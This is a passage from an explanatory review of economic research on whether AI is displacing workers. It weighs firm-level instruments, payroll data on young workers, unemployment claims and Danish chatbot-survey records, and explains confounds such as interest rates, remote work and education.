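The share w_fu is the fraction of firm f's workers between 2005 and 2009 who had graduated from university u. The shift a_u is the fraction of that university's graduates at other firms who now build AI applications. Suppose the shift is 2 percent for one university and 0.5 percent for another. A firm that drew 80 percent of its workers from the first and 20 percent from the second has a predicted value of 1.7 percent. If the proportions were reversed, the predicted value would be 0.8 percent.

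The banks BNY Mellon and State Street show why this might work. They are in similar businesses, but BNY Mellon hired mostly from universities in Pennsylvania, New York and New Jersey, while State Street hired mostly from universities in New England. If one group of universities later produced more AI specialists, the bank that hired from that group could adopt AI more cheaply.

The instruments for m_of and C_of are this prediction multiplied by the same occupation's exposure at other firms, so a firm's decision to automate one particular job does not affect them.

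Identification depends on the shares. University shares are less generic than industry shares, because a slump in banking affects banks regardless of which universities they hire from. But university shares are not entirely specific to AI, since a university that trains AI specialists usually trains other good engineers. Hampole and colleagues controlled for the predicted supply of computer and engineering graduates, and the results hardly changed. They also dropped the 50 universities that produced the most AI workers, the 50 firms that employed the most, and all high-tech industries. The effects became somewhat smaller but remained significant.

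Location remains a weakness. Firms hire from nearby universities, so the instrument also compares firms in Boston with firms in Pittsburgh and New York. Dropping Harvard and MIT doesn't change that. Comparing firms within the same city would be a more direct test.

### Large effects that offset each other

A one-standard-deviation increase in AI use raised a firm's revenue by about 10 percent and its employment by about 7 percent over five years. Within firms, the same increase in average task exposure lowered an occupation's employment by 14.6 percent relative to other occupations, while an increase in concentration raised it by 7.5 percent. Also removing each occupation's national trend reduced the effect of average exposure to 10.4 percent and left the effect of concentration about the same.

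Hampole and colleagues had reported similar within-firm effects of 14 and 8 percent in a February 2025 draft, using an instrument based on which other firms a company hired from. The agreement between the two instruments is some evidence for the result. The task estimate was less stable. It fell from 4.5 percent in the draft to 2 percent later.

The next table combines the effects for several groups of occupations. All figures are percentage changes in employment over five years, relative to the average occupation.

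| Occupation group | Average exposure | Concentration | Employer's AI use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business and financial | −9.8 | 5.9 | 1.7 | −2.2 |
| Architecture and engineering | −6.6 | 2.5 | 2.8 | −1.3 |
| Management | −2.1 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Office and administrative | 3.1 | −2.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Legal | 10.9 | −6.3 | 2.9 | 7.6 |
| Food preparation and serving | 13.3 | −6.4 | −11.4 | −4.6 |

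Business and financial workers were highly exposed, but more than three-quarters of their employment loss was offset. Food workers had little exposure, yet their employment still fell relative to other occupations because restaurants rarely adopted AI and so grew more slowly than firms that did. An analysis of only exposure and total employment by occupation would miss most of this.

Hampole and colleagues describe the overall employment effects as modest. Because the study's method makes these effects sum to zero across the workforce, it can show which occupations gained or lost employment but not whether AI changed the total number of jobs.

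### What the firm design gains

The main advantage of firm-level designs over regional ones is a better comparison group. Hampole and colleagues can compare accountants at a firm whose AI does accounting tasks with accountants at a firm whose AI does something else. This removes the effect of a slump that hits all accountants equally, which could bias a regional study, and of anything that affects all jobs at one firm. The 10.4 percent estimate comes from this comparison and is therefore the most credible in the study.

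Comparing firms answers a narrower question than comparing regions. An accountant who leaves one firm and joins another counts as a loss at the first, whereas a regional study would record no change if both firms were in the same city. The sample includes only publicly traded companies, and LinkedIn overrepresents professionals. The study also excludes computer and mathematical occupations, because so many of these workers build the AI themselves, so it has no estimate for programmers, the workers most often discussed in connection with chatbots.

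### Why the national effect drops out

All of these designs estimate relative effects. Suppose that AI affects employment growth in region i in two ways: it displaces workers in proportion to exposure x_i, and it changes growth by the same amount n everywhere, for example because cheaper goods leave people with more to spend. If growth would otherwise have been g, then

y_i = g + n + βx_i

Subtracting one region from another removes both g and n:

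y_1 − y_2 = β(x_1 − x_2)

In this example, two regions of equal size, North and South, have exposures of 0.20 and 0.10. Without AI, both would have grown by 2 percent. The table shows the results for three values of n when β is −5.

| Common effect n | Growth in North | Growth in South | Estimated slope | Average effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.50 | −5 | −0.75 |
| 0.75 | 1.75 | 2.25 | −5 | 0 |
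| 1.50 | 2.50 | 3.00 | −5 | 0.75 |

The slope is the same in every row, although AI destroys jobs in the first, has no net effect in the second and creates jobs in the third. To tell the rows apart, we would need to know that both regions would have grown by 2 percent without AI, but nobody observes that number. Adding regions doesn't help, because n is still part of the intercept.

Hampole and colleagues denote the common effect by A in their equation and call the problem the "missing intercept." The problem also affects their firm estimates. If firms that use AI grow by taking customers from firms that don't, the regression shows a large gain even when total employment stays the same.

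### From a regional estimate to a national one

Recovering n requires a model. In Huang's model, firms pay a fixed cost to adopt AI and can then perform some tasks more cheaply, and regions trade with each other. Huang chose the parameters so that the model exactly reproduces the regional employment and wage estimates, then calculated the national effect of one more firm in every thousand adopting AI.

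Estimates of AI's effect on the employment-to-population ratio range from a fall of 0.2 percentage points to a rise of 0.15 points. For wages, they range from a fall of 0.8 percent to a rise of 1 percent. The sign depends mainly on how much cheaper AI is than the workers it replaces. If the savings are small, workers lose their tasks and the economy gains little, but larger savings lower prices and raise incomes, so people spend more on things that still require labor.

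Huang's baseline assumes savings of 27 percent, which gives a rise of 0.14 points, near the top of the range. The 27 percent is an average from two experiments with generative AI, one on writing and one on customer service, while the regional estimates come from older technologies. Huang considers the savings assumption optimistic and so reports the whole range.

The range probably understates the uncertainty, because some of the model's predictions are hard to believe. In the baseline, one more adopting firm per thousand raises national output by more than 5 percent and income from capital and profits by about 30 percent. The Census Bureau now finds that 18 percent of firms use AI, an increase 180 times as large, but output has not risen nearly as much as the model would imply. The model has to match a very large regional effect of a very small change in adoption, so if the regional estimate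 partly reflects other changes in the same industries, that error carries over to the national figures.

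## Payroll records and the decline in young workers' employment

The best-known evidence that AI is already reducing employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), in which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used payroll records to compare employment in occupations more and less exposed to AI, separately for each age group. The study uses neither an instrument nor a regional comparison. The researchers have revised it several times, and in the August 2026 version, which has data through June, they call their findings early, descriptive indicators rather than causal estimates.

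### What the payroll records show

The records come from ADP, which processes payroll for firms with more than 26 million American workers. The main sample follows a fixed set of these firms from January 2021 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. A second sample follows firms from January 2018 to show what happened before ChatGPT. Job titles are missing for about 30 percent of the sample, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues filled in what they could from the same worker's records in other months. They sorted occupations into five groups by the GPT-4 version of Eloundou and colleagues' capability score.

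Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. These figures don't suggest economy-wide displacement. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three fifths (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). In July 2025, this gap was 15 percent. Older workers show no comparable gap, and because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, the decline in their employment hardly affects the total.

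The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young workers into exposed jobs. Young workers already in those jobs did not leave or lose them more often than before. If AI caused the drop in hiring, it would still count as displacement, since employers would want fewer workers.

The 19 percent is a relative effect, and it overstates how many jobs disappeared. Suppose that exposed and unexposed occupations would each employ 100 young people, but five who would have become programmers take warehouse jobs instead. Exposed occupations then employ 95 and unexposed ones 105, a gap of almost 10 percent, although nobody is out of work. In the ADP sample, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9 percent.

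The gap is also larger in these firms than in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth fell by 13.2 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth in the ADP sample, but by only 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, with an interval for the change of −5.5 to 1.1. The two sources give similar gaps for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ most for education, health and public administration, where exposed young workers' relative employment rose in the survey. Changes in the survey's population weights may explain part of the difference, but the 19 percent figure is not a national estimate.

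### What firm-by-time effects remove

Young people in exposed jobs may simply work for the wrong firms. If their employers had expanded too fast in 2021, they would have cut hiring afterward with or without AI. To deal with this possibility, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also estimate

log E[y_fqt] = γ_qt + α_fq + δ_ft

Here y_fqt is the number of workers that firm f employs in exposure group q in month t. The term α_fq allows for permanent differences in staffing, such as a bank having more exposed workers than a hotel. The firm-by-time effect, δ_ft, takes a separate value for each firm in each month and absorbs any change that affects all of the firm's exposure groups in the same proportion. The term γ_qt measures the change in group q's employment since November 2022 relative to the least exposed group in the same firm.

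Suppose a firm employs 100 young people in highly exposed jobs and 50 in the least exposed ones. If it cuts both groups by a fifth, to 80 and 40, the firm-by-time effect δ_ft absorbs the whole change and γ is zero. If it cuts them to 70 and 40, γ is log(0.70) − log(0.80), or about −0.13. Each age group has its own regression, so δ_ft also absorbs the effect of a firm's decision to hire fewer young people for every kind of job.

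The firm-by-time effect does not control for anything that changes the mix of jobs within a firm. A company that postpones new products may stop hiring junior analysts while still needing warehouse staff, and a company that moves its bookkeeping abroad needs fewer bookkeepers. Either change would lower γ just as AI would. The firm-by-time effect can also absorb part of AI's own effect. If a translation agency loses customers to AI and shrinks as a whole, the estimate of γ includes none of that loss.

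Earlier versions of the study reported headline declines of 13 and then 16 percent, from regressions that adjusted for firm-level shocks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have since improved how they match occupations to scores and filled in missing occupations. The table shows how the estimates for ages 22 to 25 changed. They are in log points, which are close to percentages at this size.

| Version and sample | Most exposed fifth | Second most exposed fifth |
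|---|---|---|
| August 2025, larger firms only | −11.7 (p = 0.02) | −10.5 (p = 0.02) |
| August 2026, larger firms only | −5.3 (p = 0.26) | −12.8 (p = 0.02) |
| August 2026, nearly all firms with workers in every group | −6.8 (p = 0.03) | −11.3 (p = 0.003) |

With the original sample rules, the estimate for the most exposed fifth has more than halved and is no longer significant, even though the unadjusted gap widened over the same period. The second most exposed fifth now shows the larger decline, which would be unexpected if displacement rose steadily with exposure. Without firm effects, employment in the most exposed fifth fell by 19.3 percentage points relative to the least exposed. The samples and weights differ, but the contrast suggests that much of the unadjusted gap reflects differences between firms.

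The p-values are probably too low as well. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cluster standard errors by firm, which, like clustering by state, doesn't account for shocks that hit an occupation everywhere at once, such as a bad year for bookkeepers.

### One date for every occupation

Firm effects don't change the basic structure of the design. ChatGPT's release is one date common to every firm and occupation, so the study, like other before/after comparisons, has a single shift and relies on parallel trends. Monthly data may seem to help, since there are 43 months between November 2022 and June 2026. But if a_t is the effect of AI on exposed occupations by month t, r_t the effect of higher interest rates and h_t the effect of a general hiring slowdown, each relative to the least exposed occupations, then the estimate is

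γ_t = a_t + r_t + h_t

Each additional month adds one estimate and three unknowns. More firms and workers measure the sum more precisely without separating its parts.

Late 2022 is also a somewhat arbitrary starting date. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, point out that language models were improving steadily before November 2022 and have improved faster since. ChatGPT suddenly made the public aware of AI, but AI's abilities did not jump at the same time. Employers may also hire according to what they expect AI to do later. If AI's effect has no clear starting date, a test for a break at the end of 2022 can miss it, and a break at that date need not be due to AI.

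Comparing age groups helps more, because a slump that affects all bookkeepers equally should also reduce the employment of 45-year-old bookkeepers, and theirs did not fall behind. The remaining possible causes are those that particularly affect young people in exposed occupations, such as a hiring slowdown. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more people enter them at 22 or later. Suppose one occupation must hire 40 young people a year for every 100 it employs to stay the same size, and another must hire 20. If all employers cut hiring by a tenth, the first shrinks by 4 percent and the second by 2 percent.

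Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds, where exposed and unexposed occupations differ less in how much they depend on new entrants. This answers the part of the objection that concerns graduation, but it doesn't rule out a slowdown in which employers cut junior office hiring more than other hiring.

### Exposed jobs weakened before ChatGPT

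In the sample that begins in 2018, trends were not parallel before ChatGPT. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, when many office workers could work from home and restaurants closed. Relative employment then fell by about 30 points, returning to its 2018–2019 level by November 2022 and ending about 17 points below it.

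Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that if the later decline were only the end of a pandemic boom, it would have stopped once the boom had unwound. Instead it continued for more than three years. This answers the simplest version of the objection well. But the relative decline averaged about 5 points a year both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so its average pace shows no change at that date. The cause of the decline in 2021 could have continued, or AI could have taken over just as the earlier cause faded.

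Frank and colleagues found a similar problem in unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025. For 22 broad occupation groups in each state, they divided the number of people receiving benefits by employment, which approximates a worker's risk of claiming unemployment. Their exposure score ranges from 0.07 for construction to 0.74 for computer and mathematical jobs. The risk is usually 20 to 80 percent lower in exposed occupations. From early 2022 this gap shrank quickly, and in some quarters between 2023 and 2025 it disappeared. Risk in the most exposed occupations rose before ChatGPT's release and leveled off soon after, although it rose later for computer workers in a few states, including California and Washington.

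Earlier AI tools are unlikely to explain the rise in risk. GitHub's Copilot, which suggests computer code, became publicly available in June 2022, but the risk also rose for office clerks, engineers and legal workers, who had little use for it.

The benefit records cover few people looking for a first job, since most of them can't claim benefits, so Frank and colleagues also studied 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onward entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier cohorts, and the gaps opened before ChatGPT's release, in some cases a year before. This evidence is a stronger challenge to the payroll study than the benefit records are, because it concerns the same kind of young workers and the same mechanism, reduced entry.

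### Interest rates

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Iscenko and Curto Millet suggested this as a rival explanation in a working paper for the Economic Innovation Group (EIG, 2026). Frank and colleagues tested it by letting the effect of exposure on unemployment risk vary with the federal funds rate. The risk in exposed occupations rose with the rate by enough to account for most of the narrowing. The additional effect of exposure after ChatGPT's release was large and highly significant without the interest rate term, but not significant once the regression included it.

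Brynjolfsson and colleagues disagreed, arguing in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that interest rates are not a good explanation for the disproportionate decline in entry-level hiring. They tested this in the August 2026 revision, using estimates of how strongly each occupation's employment responded to interest rates before 2020. These estimates are negatively correlated with AI exposure, since construction is very sensitive to interest rates and has little exposure to AI. The decline for the most exposed fifth is 17.8 percentage points when controlling for these estimates and 17.9 without the control.

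The two tests fail in different ways. Frank and colleagues use an interest rate that is the same for all occupations, much like the date of ChatGPT's release. It was low before 2022 and high afterward, so its coefficient also captures anything else that changed for exposed occupations over those years, possibly including AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use a measure that varies between occupations but, as they acknowledge, mostly reflects goods-producing industries. It may be a poor measure of how rate increases affected software companies in 2022.

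The gap for young workers kept widening through June 2026, even after interest rates stopped rising and then fell. This supports Brynjolfsson and colleagues on one point, because the simplest version of the interest rate explanation predicts a recovery once rates fall. Rates could still be the main cause if their effect lasted for years after they peaked. That is possible, because a firm that has learned to operate with fewer juniors may not start hiring them again.

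### Technology firms, remote work and education

The table shows how other controls change the estimate for ages 22 to 25. Each figure is the change in employment from November 2022 to June 2026 in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed, in percentage points.

| Controls | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
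| Whether the job can be done from home | −17.3 | 4.0 |
| Remote work offered in job postings | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| Interest rates, remote work in postings and college share together | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue most convincingly against a slump in technology hiring as the explanation. In the sample that begins in 2021, the estimate is −19.3 points. It is −19.0 without computer occupations and −16.6 without technology firms, so programmers and their employers can't account for most of the gap. These results also weaken explanations based on the 2022 tax change that made software development more expensive.

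The role of remote work is less settled. Managers may find it harder to train beginners who work from home and so hire fewer of them. The payroll estimate holds with both controls for remote work, but Lambert and Schindler found in online profiles and job postings that AI exposure predicts little once they account for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran nearly the same regression on ADP data, with the share of junior workers among new hires as the outcome, and found the reverse, with AI exposure mattering more and remote work less. They attribute the disagreement mainly to the data, though the two studies also define junior workers differently, and neither result explains why the data disagree.

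The strongest remaining objection concerns education. Controlling for the share of graduates in an occupation halves the estimate, and in the sample that begins in 2021 the estimate shrinks to −5.9 points and is far from significant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that AI may affect jobs through education, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from books. In that case, controlling for education removes part of the effect they want to measure. If instead the pandemic harmed students' education or demand for graduates fell for other reasons, the smaller estimate is closer to the truth.

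These readings are hard to tell apart in the data, because graduates make up at most 35 percent of workers in every occupation in the least exposed fifth. Splitting the sample by graduate share gives mixed evidence. In occupations with few graduates, young workers' employment fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed, so the pattern is not limited to graduates. In occupations where most workers are graduates, employment fell overall, but exposure made much less difference. If AI were displacing young workers, exposure should have made a clearer difference there too.

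Brynjolfsson and colleagues also point out that the decline is concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks rather than to assist with them. Interest rates and remote work would not obviously produce that pattern. But ADP anonymizes its client firms, so researchers can't link them to data on AI adoption, as they can with Danish records, to check whether the firms that use AI are the ones hiring fewer young people.

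### The same pattern in earlier downturns

If employers routinely cut young office workers first when business is weak, a similar gap should appear in recessions before generative AI. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) looks for this gap in government records of private employment by state and industry. It calculates how employment of 22- to 24-year-olds changed in the most exposed fifth of industries relative to other industries, then subtracts the same difference for 35- to 44-year-olds. The table shows changes in log employment in three periods, for the 21 states with data for all three.

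| Group | 2001 and after | 2008–09 and after | Late 2021–2022 to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed industries | −0.108 | −0.259 | −0.143 |
| Young, other industries | 0.062 | −0.090 | 0.082 |
| Older, exposed industries | −0.068 | −0.077 | 0.023 |
| Older, other industries | −0.065 | −0.101 | 0.069 |
| Young relative to older, exposed relative to other | −0.168 | −0.193 | −0.178 |

The three figures in the last row are nearly the same, with standard errors of about 0.04 to 0.05. A gap of this size can therefore arise without generative AI, so the main pattern in the payroll study is not distinctive evidence of AI.

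But there was no comparable recession in the latest period. After 2001 and 2008, older workers' employment fell in both exposed and other industries. Recently, it grew in other industries and did not detectably fall in exposed ones. Meng and Chen also calculated the gap for 30 overlapping windows outside the 2007–2009 recession, and 95 percent of the results lay between −0.084 and 0.083. The recent gap is thus typical of a downturn but unusual for ordinary times. AI or an unusually weak market for new hires could explain it.

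Their randomization test points to the same uncertainty. A gap as large as the real one almost never appeared when they shuffled exposure scores among all industries (p = 0.002), but it appeared fairly often when they shuffled scores only among industries in the same broad sector (p = 0.121). Much of the evidence therefore comes from comparing broad sectors, such as finance and restaurants, that differ in many ways besides AI exposure.

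Meng and Chen also used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. Its data are by occupation instead of industry and run through September 2026. Relative to January–October 2022, the gap between young and older workers in exposed occupations was −0.018 from November 2022 to June 2025, and −0.127 from July 2025 on, with a standard error of 0.056. The survey is small and could reliably detect only a gap of about 0.11 or larger in the earlier period, so the small estimate for that period doesn't contradict the payroll records. The later estimate is fragile, shrinking to −0.020 when each combination of occupation, state and month counts equally. Their own measure of sensitivity to interest rates was too weak to rule interest rates in or out as an explanation.

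### Unemployment claims in California

Payroll headcounts alone do not distinguish layoffs from slower hiring. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) sorts new claims for unemployment benefits through May 2026 by the claimant's previous occupation. It finds no statewide rise in claims from exposed occupations that would suggest a wave of AI layoffs. The most exposed quarter's share of claims did rise, from 27.8 percent in 2017–2019 to 30.3 percent in 2023–2025.

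Claims did rise for some groups. Monthly claims from bachelor's degree holders in highly exposed jobs rose from about 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, partly for seasonal reasons, and were still about 16,000 in May 2026. In the southern San Francisco Bay Area, claims from exposed occupations rose by more than 50 percent and stayed higher than in the rest of the state.

Hyman and colleagues compared groups by setting each group's claims to 100 in November 2022 and subtracting one series from the other. If claims from exposed graduates stood at 130 and those from unexposed graduates at 110, the estimate for that month would be 20. They wrote this as a difference-in-differences regression, but with only two series it has as many coefficients as data points. It fits the data exactly and has no standard errors, so the results can't be used to tell whether a difference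 is larger than chance would produce.

Claims from exposed graduates were already following a different trend before ChatGPT's release. The comparison between exposed workers in the Bay Area and elsewhere in California shows no such earlier trend, and Hyman and colleagues consider it among their strongest evidence. But technology companies had hired most in the Bay Area during the pandemic, and the average AI exposure of claimants there began to rise several months before ChatGPT's release. The hiring boom is a weaker explanation for why claims remained higher into 2026.

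The tracker can detect large layoffs. At six employers that publicly attributed mass layoffs to AI, claims rose sharply in the week of the layoffs, and about 58 percent of the affected workers filed within ten weeks. The employers' statements don't prove that AI caused the layoffs, since a company may prefer to blame AI for cuts it is making to save money.

Unemployment claims from exposed occupations rose about equally in all age groups. This does not contradict the payroll study, because people who were never hired have no layoff to file a claim for, and many young workers have not earned enough to qualify for benefits. The two studies measure different ways employment can fall, so neither can be used to check the other's main result.

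### Graduates looking for work in summer 2026

Household surveys should include people who never got hired. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026), Fairlie and Wu used the Current Population Survey to study 22- to 25-year-olds who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer in school. They focused on June, July and August 2026 because graduates enter the job market in summer, when their unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. They argue that 2026 may also be the first year employers used AI widely enough for an effect to be visible.

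Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike compared with the same months of the previous four years. It also did not rise significantly relative to older graduates, who face the same demand for educated workers, or relative to young people without degrees, who face the same market for beginners. When Fairlie and Wu also counted people who wanted a job but were not actively looking for one, the unemployment rate was nearly two points higher but still did not increase significantly in 2026.

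Using two comparison groups is an improvement, since a general hiring slowdown for young people would also affect those without degrees. However, if AI had already reduced hiring in 2023, 2024 and 2025, the baseline of recent summers includes part of its effect. Survey samples of recent graduates are also small, so a modest increase could go undetected.

Both studies could be right. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst and now works in a restaurant adds to the employment gap in the payroll records but is not unemployed. Fairlie and Wu's result makes it less likely that AI has left large numbers of graduates without any job, but it provides little evidence about whether they found the jobs they trained for. Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations where remote work was more available, so remote work remains a possible explanation even though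 the payroll study's controls seemed to rule it out.

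## Danish records linked to surveys of chatbot use

American payroll records show which occupations employ fewer young people, but not which employers use AI. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed Danish workers about chatbots and linked their answers to monthly government records of earnings, hours and occupations. They could therefore compare people in the same exposed occupation whose employers had taken different approaches to AI.

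### Who used chatbots

In late 2024, Statistics Denmark invited 115,000 workers in 11 occupations to take the survey. All 11 occupations, including software developers, office clerks, teachers, accountants and customer support workers, have tasks that chatbots can speed up. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces completed it. They were about three years older than the invited group but had similar earnings. Humlum and Vestergaard offered randomly chosen people a larger prize for taking part, which raised the response rate without systematically changing the answers.

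About 43 percent of workers had an employer that encouraged chatbot use, and only 6 percent had one that banned it. Even where the employer offered no encouragement, company chatbot or training, 41 percent of workers had used a chatbot at work and 7 percent used one daily. With encouragement alone, the figures were 76 and 18 percent. Because hardly any workplaces had no AI use, the study compares workplaces with more use to those with less.

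Employers choose whether to encourage chatbot use, so selection could bias the comparison. More productive and younger firms encouraged use somewhat more often, but firms' age, size, productivity and ownership explained only 1.3 percent of the variation in encouragement within occupations. This small share is reassuring, but the data don't include firms' plans for the coming year.

### Earnings and hours of chatbot users

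Humlum and Vestergaard compared workers using a difference-in-differences design around November 2022, controlling for occupation, age, sex and experience. Compared with non-users whose employers did not encourage chatbot use, users earned about 9 percent more if their employer encouraged it and 4 percent more if their employer did not. Both gaps existed before ChatGPT and did not change afterward. The monthly estimates rule out changes in earnings larger than 3 percent, and the yearly estimates rule out changes larger than 2 percent. Humlum and Vestergaard also found no effect among daily users or among people who said chatbots saved them more than an hour a day.

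The 2 percent bound is less strict for effects that build up gradually. Users' earnings were growing slightly faster than non-users' before ChatGPT, so the yearly estimates subtract a separate trend for users. Because that trend is fitted to the whole period, including the two years after the release, it absorbs part of any gradual effect. The one outcome that did change shows how large this reduction can be. By December 2024, users had increased their work in their latest occupation by about 4 percent of a full-time job relative to non-users, because more of them had recently switched occupations. In the yearly estimates with trends, the increase for 2024 is only 1.3 percent.

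A bigger limitation for studying displacement is that everyone invited to the survey still worked in one of the 11 occupations in June 2024. Someone who lost an accounting job in 2023 and became a bus driver could not be in the sample. The comparison of workers is therefore better evidence about the pay of people who kept these jobs than about whether the jobs disappeared.

### Splitting the decline by employer

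The comparison of workplaces is more informative because the government records cover everyone who worked there, including people who later left. Total hours in the exposed occupations changed similarly at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use and those that did not, and the estimates rule out effects larger than 2 percent. Hiring, separations and the hours of existing staff also changed similarly. The results were similar when Humlum and Vestergaard classified workplaces by colleagues' reports instead of the worker's own answer.

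The decline in young workers' employment does appear in Denmark. In October 2022, people aged 22 to 25 held about 8 percent of jobs in the 11 occupations. By December 2024, their share had fallen by about 0.6 percentage points. Their employment fell in several occupations, including software development, law, marketing and IT support.

The most useful test for exposure designs is to split this decline by whether the employer adopted AI. Let c be the change in young workers' share that would have happened without AI. Let a_1 and a_0 be AI's effects at adopting and other workplaces, and p the fraction of workplaces that adopt. The total change in exposed occupations is then

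c + p a_1 + (1 − p) a_0

whereas the difference between the two kinds of workplace is

(c + a_1) − (c + a_0) = a_1 − a_0

To separate c from AI's effect, an exposure design has to find less exposed occupations with the same c. The Danish comparison doesn't need such occupations, as long as c is the same at both kinds of workplace in an occupation. For example, if higher interest rates reduce hiring of beginner programmers equally at all employers, the difference between the two kinds of workplace doesn't change.

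Humlum and Vestergaard found no difference in how young workers' share changed between workplaces that encouraged chatbots and those that did not, with a confidence interval that excludes effects larger than about a third of a percentage point. They then calculated that AI could explain less than a quarter of the 0.6-point decline in the overall share. If every workplace that encouraged chatbots had the largest decline the interval allows, the overall share would have fallen by 0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 points. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, a summary from the paper's publisher, RFBerlin, states that firms adopting generative AI do not drive the decline.

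That calculation assumes AI had no effect at workplaces that did not encourage it, even though many of their workers used chatbots. Suppose instead that the effect is proportional to the fraction of workers who have used one. Encouragement raises that fraction by about 36 percentage points, and about 60 percent of all respondents had used a chatbot. The largest decline AI could explain is then

0.33 × 0.60 / 0.36 = 0.55 points

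which is nearly all of it. If only daily use matters, the figure is about 0.4 points. These are upper limits, and the estimates themselves are close to zero. The evidence against employers' chatbot policies as the cause is strong, but the evidence against chatbot use in general is weaker.

The result also provides little evidence about programmers, because office clerks held about half of young workers' jobs in the 11 occupations and software developers held 8 percent. The separate estimates for each occupation are also near zero, but their confidence intervals are wide.

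### If the decline is the same at firms that did not adopt

An equal decline at adopting and other workplaces means that a_1 and a_0 are equal, but not necessarily zero. The simplest explanation is that both are zero and something other than AI, such as a weaker economy, reduced hiring everywhere. In that case, a researcher using an exposure design would mistake c for displacement.

AI could also affect employers that have not adopted it. Humlum and Vestergaard mention that firms may have stopped hiring beginners because they expected AI to do the work later. Such a freeze would be an effect of AI but not strictly displacement, because AI would not yet be doing the tasks.

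Competition could also hide displacement. Suppose there are two equally large groups of firms, and AI lets the adopters do the same work with 5 percent fewer people. The adopters also win business from the other group, which adds 2.5 percent to their own employment and takes 2.5 percent from their rivals'. Employment then falls by 2.5 percent in both groups, so comparing them shows no effect.

Humlum and Vestergaard argue that such spillovers must be small. In their model, adopters can affect other firms only if their own results change, and neither earnings nor employment changed at adopting workplaces. However, they infer productivity gains from workers' earnings. Users reported saving about 3 percent of their working time, and if employers kept the benefit instead of raising pay, the model would show no productivity gain even though there was one.

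Two other findings support their conclusion more directly. The 11 occupations kept a stable share of about 20 percent of all hours worked in Denmark. In the example of competing firms, that share would fall unless other occupations shrank too. In addition, 99.5 percent of non-users said that chatbots had not affected their earnings. Neither finding rules out a small loss confined to beginners, because beginners work a small share of total hours and people who were never hired did not answer the survey.

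### Denmark in 2024 and other evidence on adopters

Danish employers can hire and fire about as cheaply as American ones, but collective agreements cover about 81 percent of Danish workers. Pay for most teachers is set centrally, whereas software developers negotiate almost entirely with their own employers. Neither group shows an effect on earnings, which suggests that rigid pay doesn't fully explain the lack of one. The Danish sample also differs from the American payroll sample because teachers and office clerks gave nearly half of its responses. Most of the teachers and about half of the clerks work in the public sector, where employers may have less reason to cut junior staff to save money.

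In contrast to the Danish results, Hosseini and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at American firms that adopted generative AI, mainly through slower hiring, while senior employment barely changed, according to ProMarket. Their study covered about 62 million workers at 285,000 firms, and it identified adopters from job postings that ask for generative AI skills. A firm that recruits people to build AI into its operations has probably gone much further than one that encourages staff to use a chatbot, so the Danish and American results could both be right. However, a firm that recruits for these skills may also have been changing its mix of junior and senior staff for other reasons.

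In *Same Storm, Different Boats*, Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues (2026) also found a shift away from young workers within employers in Sweden, whose labor market is more like Denmark's. The shift came after generative AI arrived, with no matching fall in total demand for labor. They attribute the broad decline in job advertisements to higher interest rates, because Sweden's central bank began raising them seven months before ChatGPT's release. The study compares more and less exposed jobs within employers, so it does not show whether the shift was larger at employers that use AI.

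The Danish records end in December 2024, before AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own were widely used. A chatbot can draft an e-mail, but someone still has to ask for the draft and send it. The Danish result is therefore evidence about the first two years of chatbots. Employers may respond differently to systems that need less supervision.

### How much displacement a null result rules out

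An estimate near zero is informative only if displacement would have produced a noticeably different one. In a November 2026 companion to their paper on young workers, Meng and Chen made this comparison by asking how many jobs would have disappeared if employers had used the time AI saves to cut staff.

For Denmark, they start from the largest fall in young workers' share that the confidence interval allows, 0.33 percentage points. Suppose a workplace loses a fraction L of its jobs, all held by people aged 22 to 25, while older workers' employment stays the same. Young workers' share falls from 0.08 to (0.08 − L) / (1 − L). Setting the fall equal to 0.0033 and solving for L gives

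L = 0.0033 / (1 − 0.08 + 0.0033) ≈ 0.0036

In a workplace with 1,000 employees, this is 3.6 of the 80 jobs held by young people, or about 4.5 percent of them.

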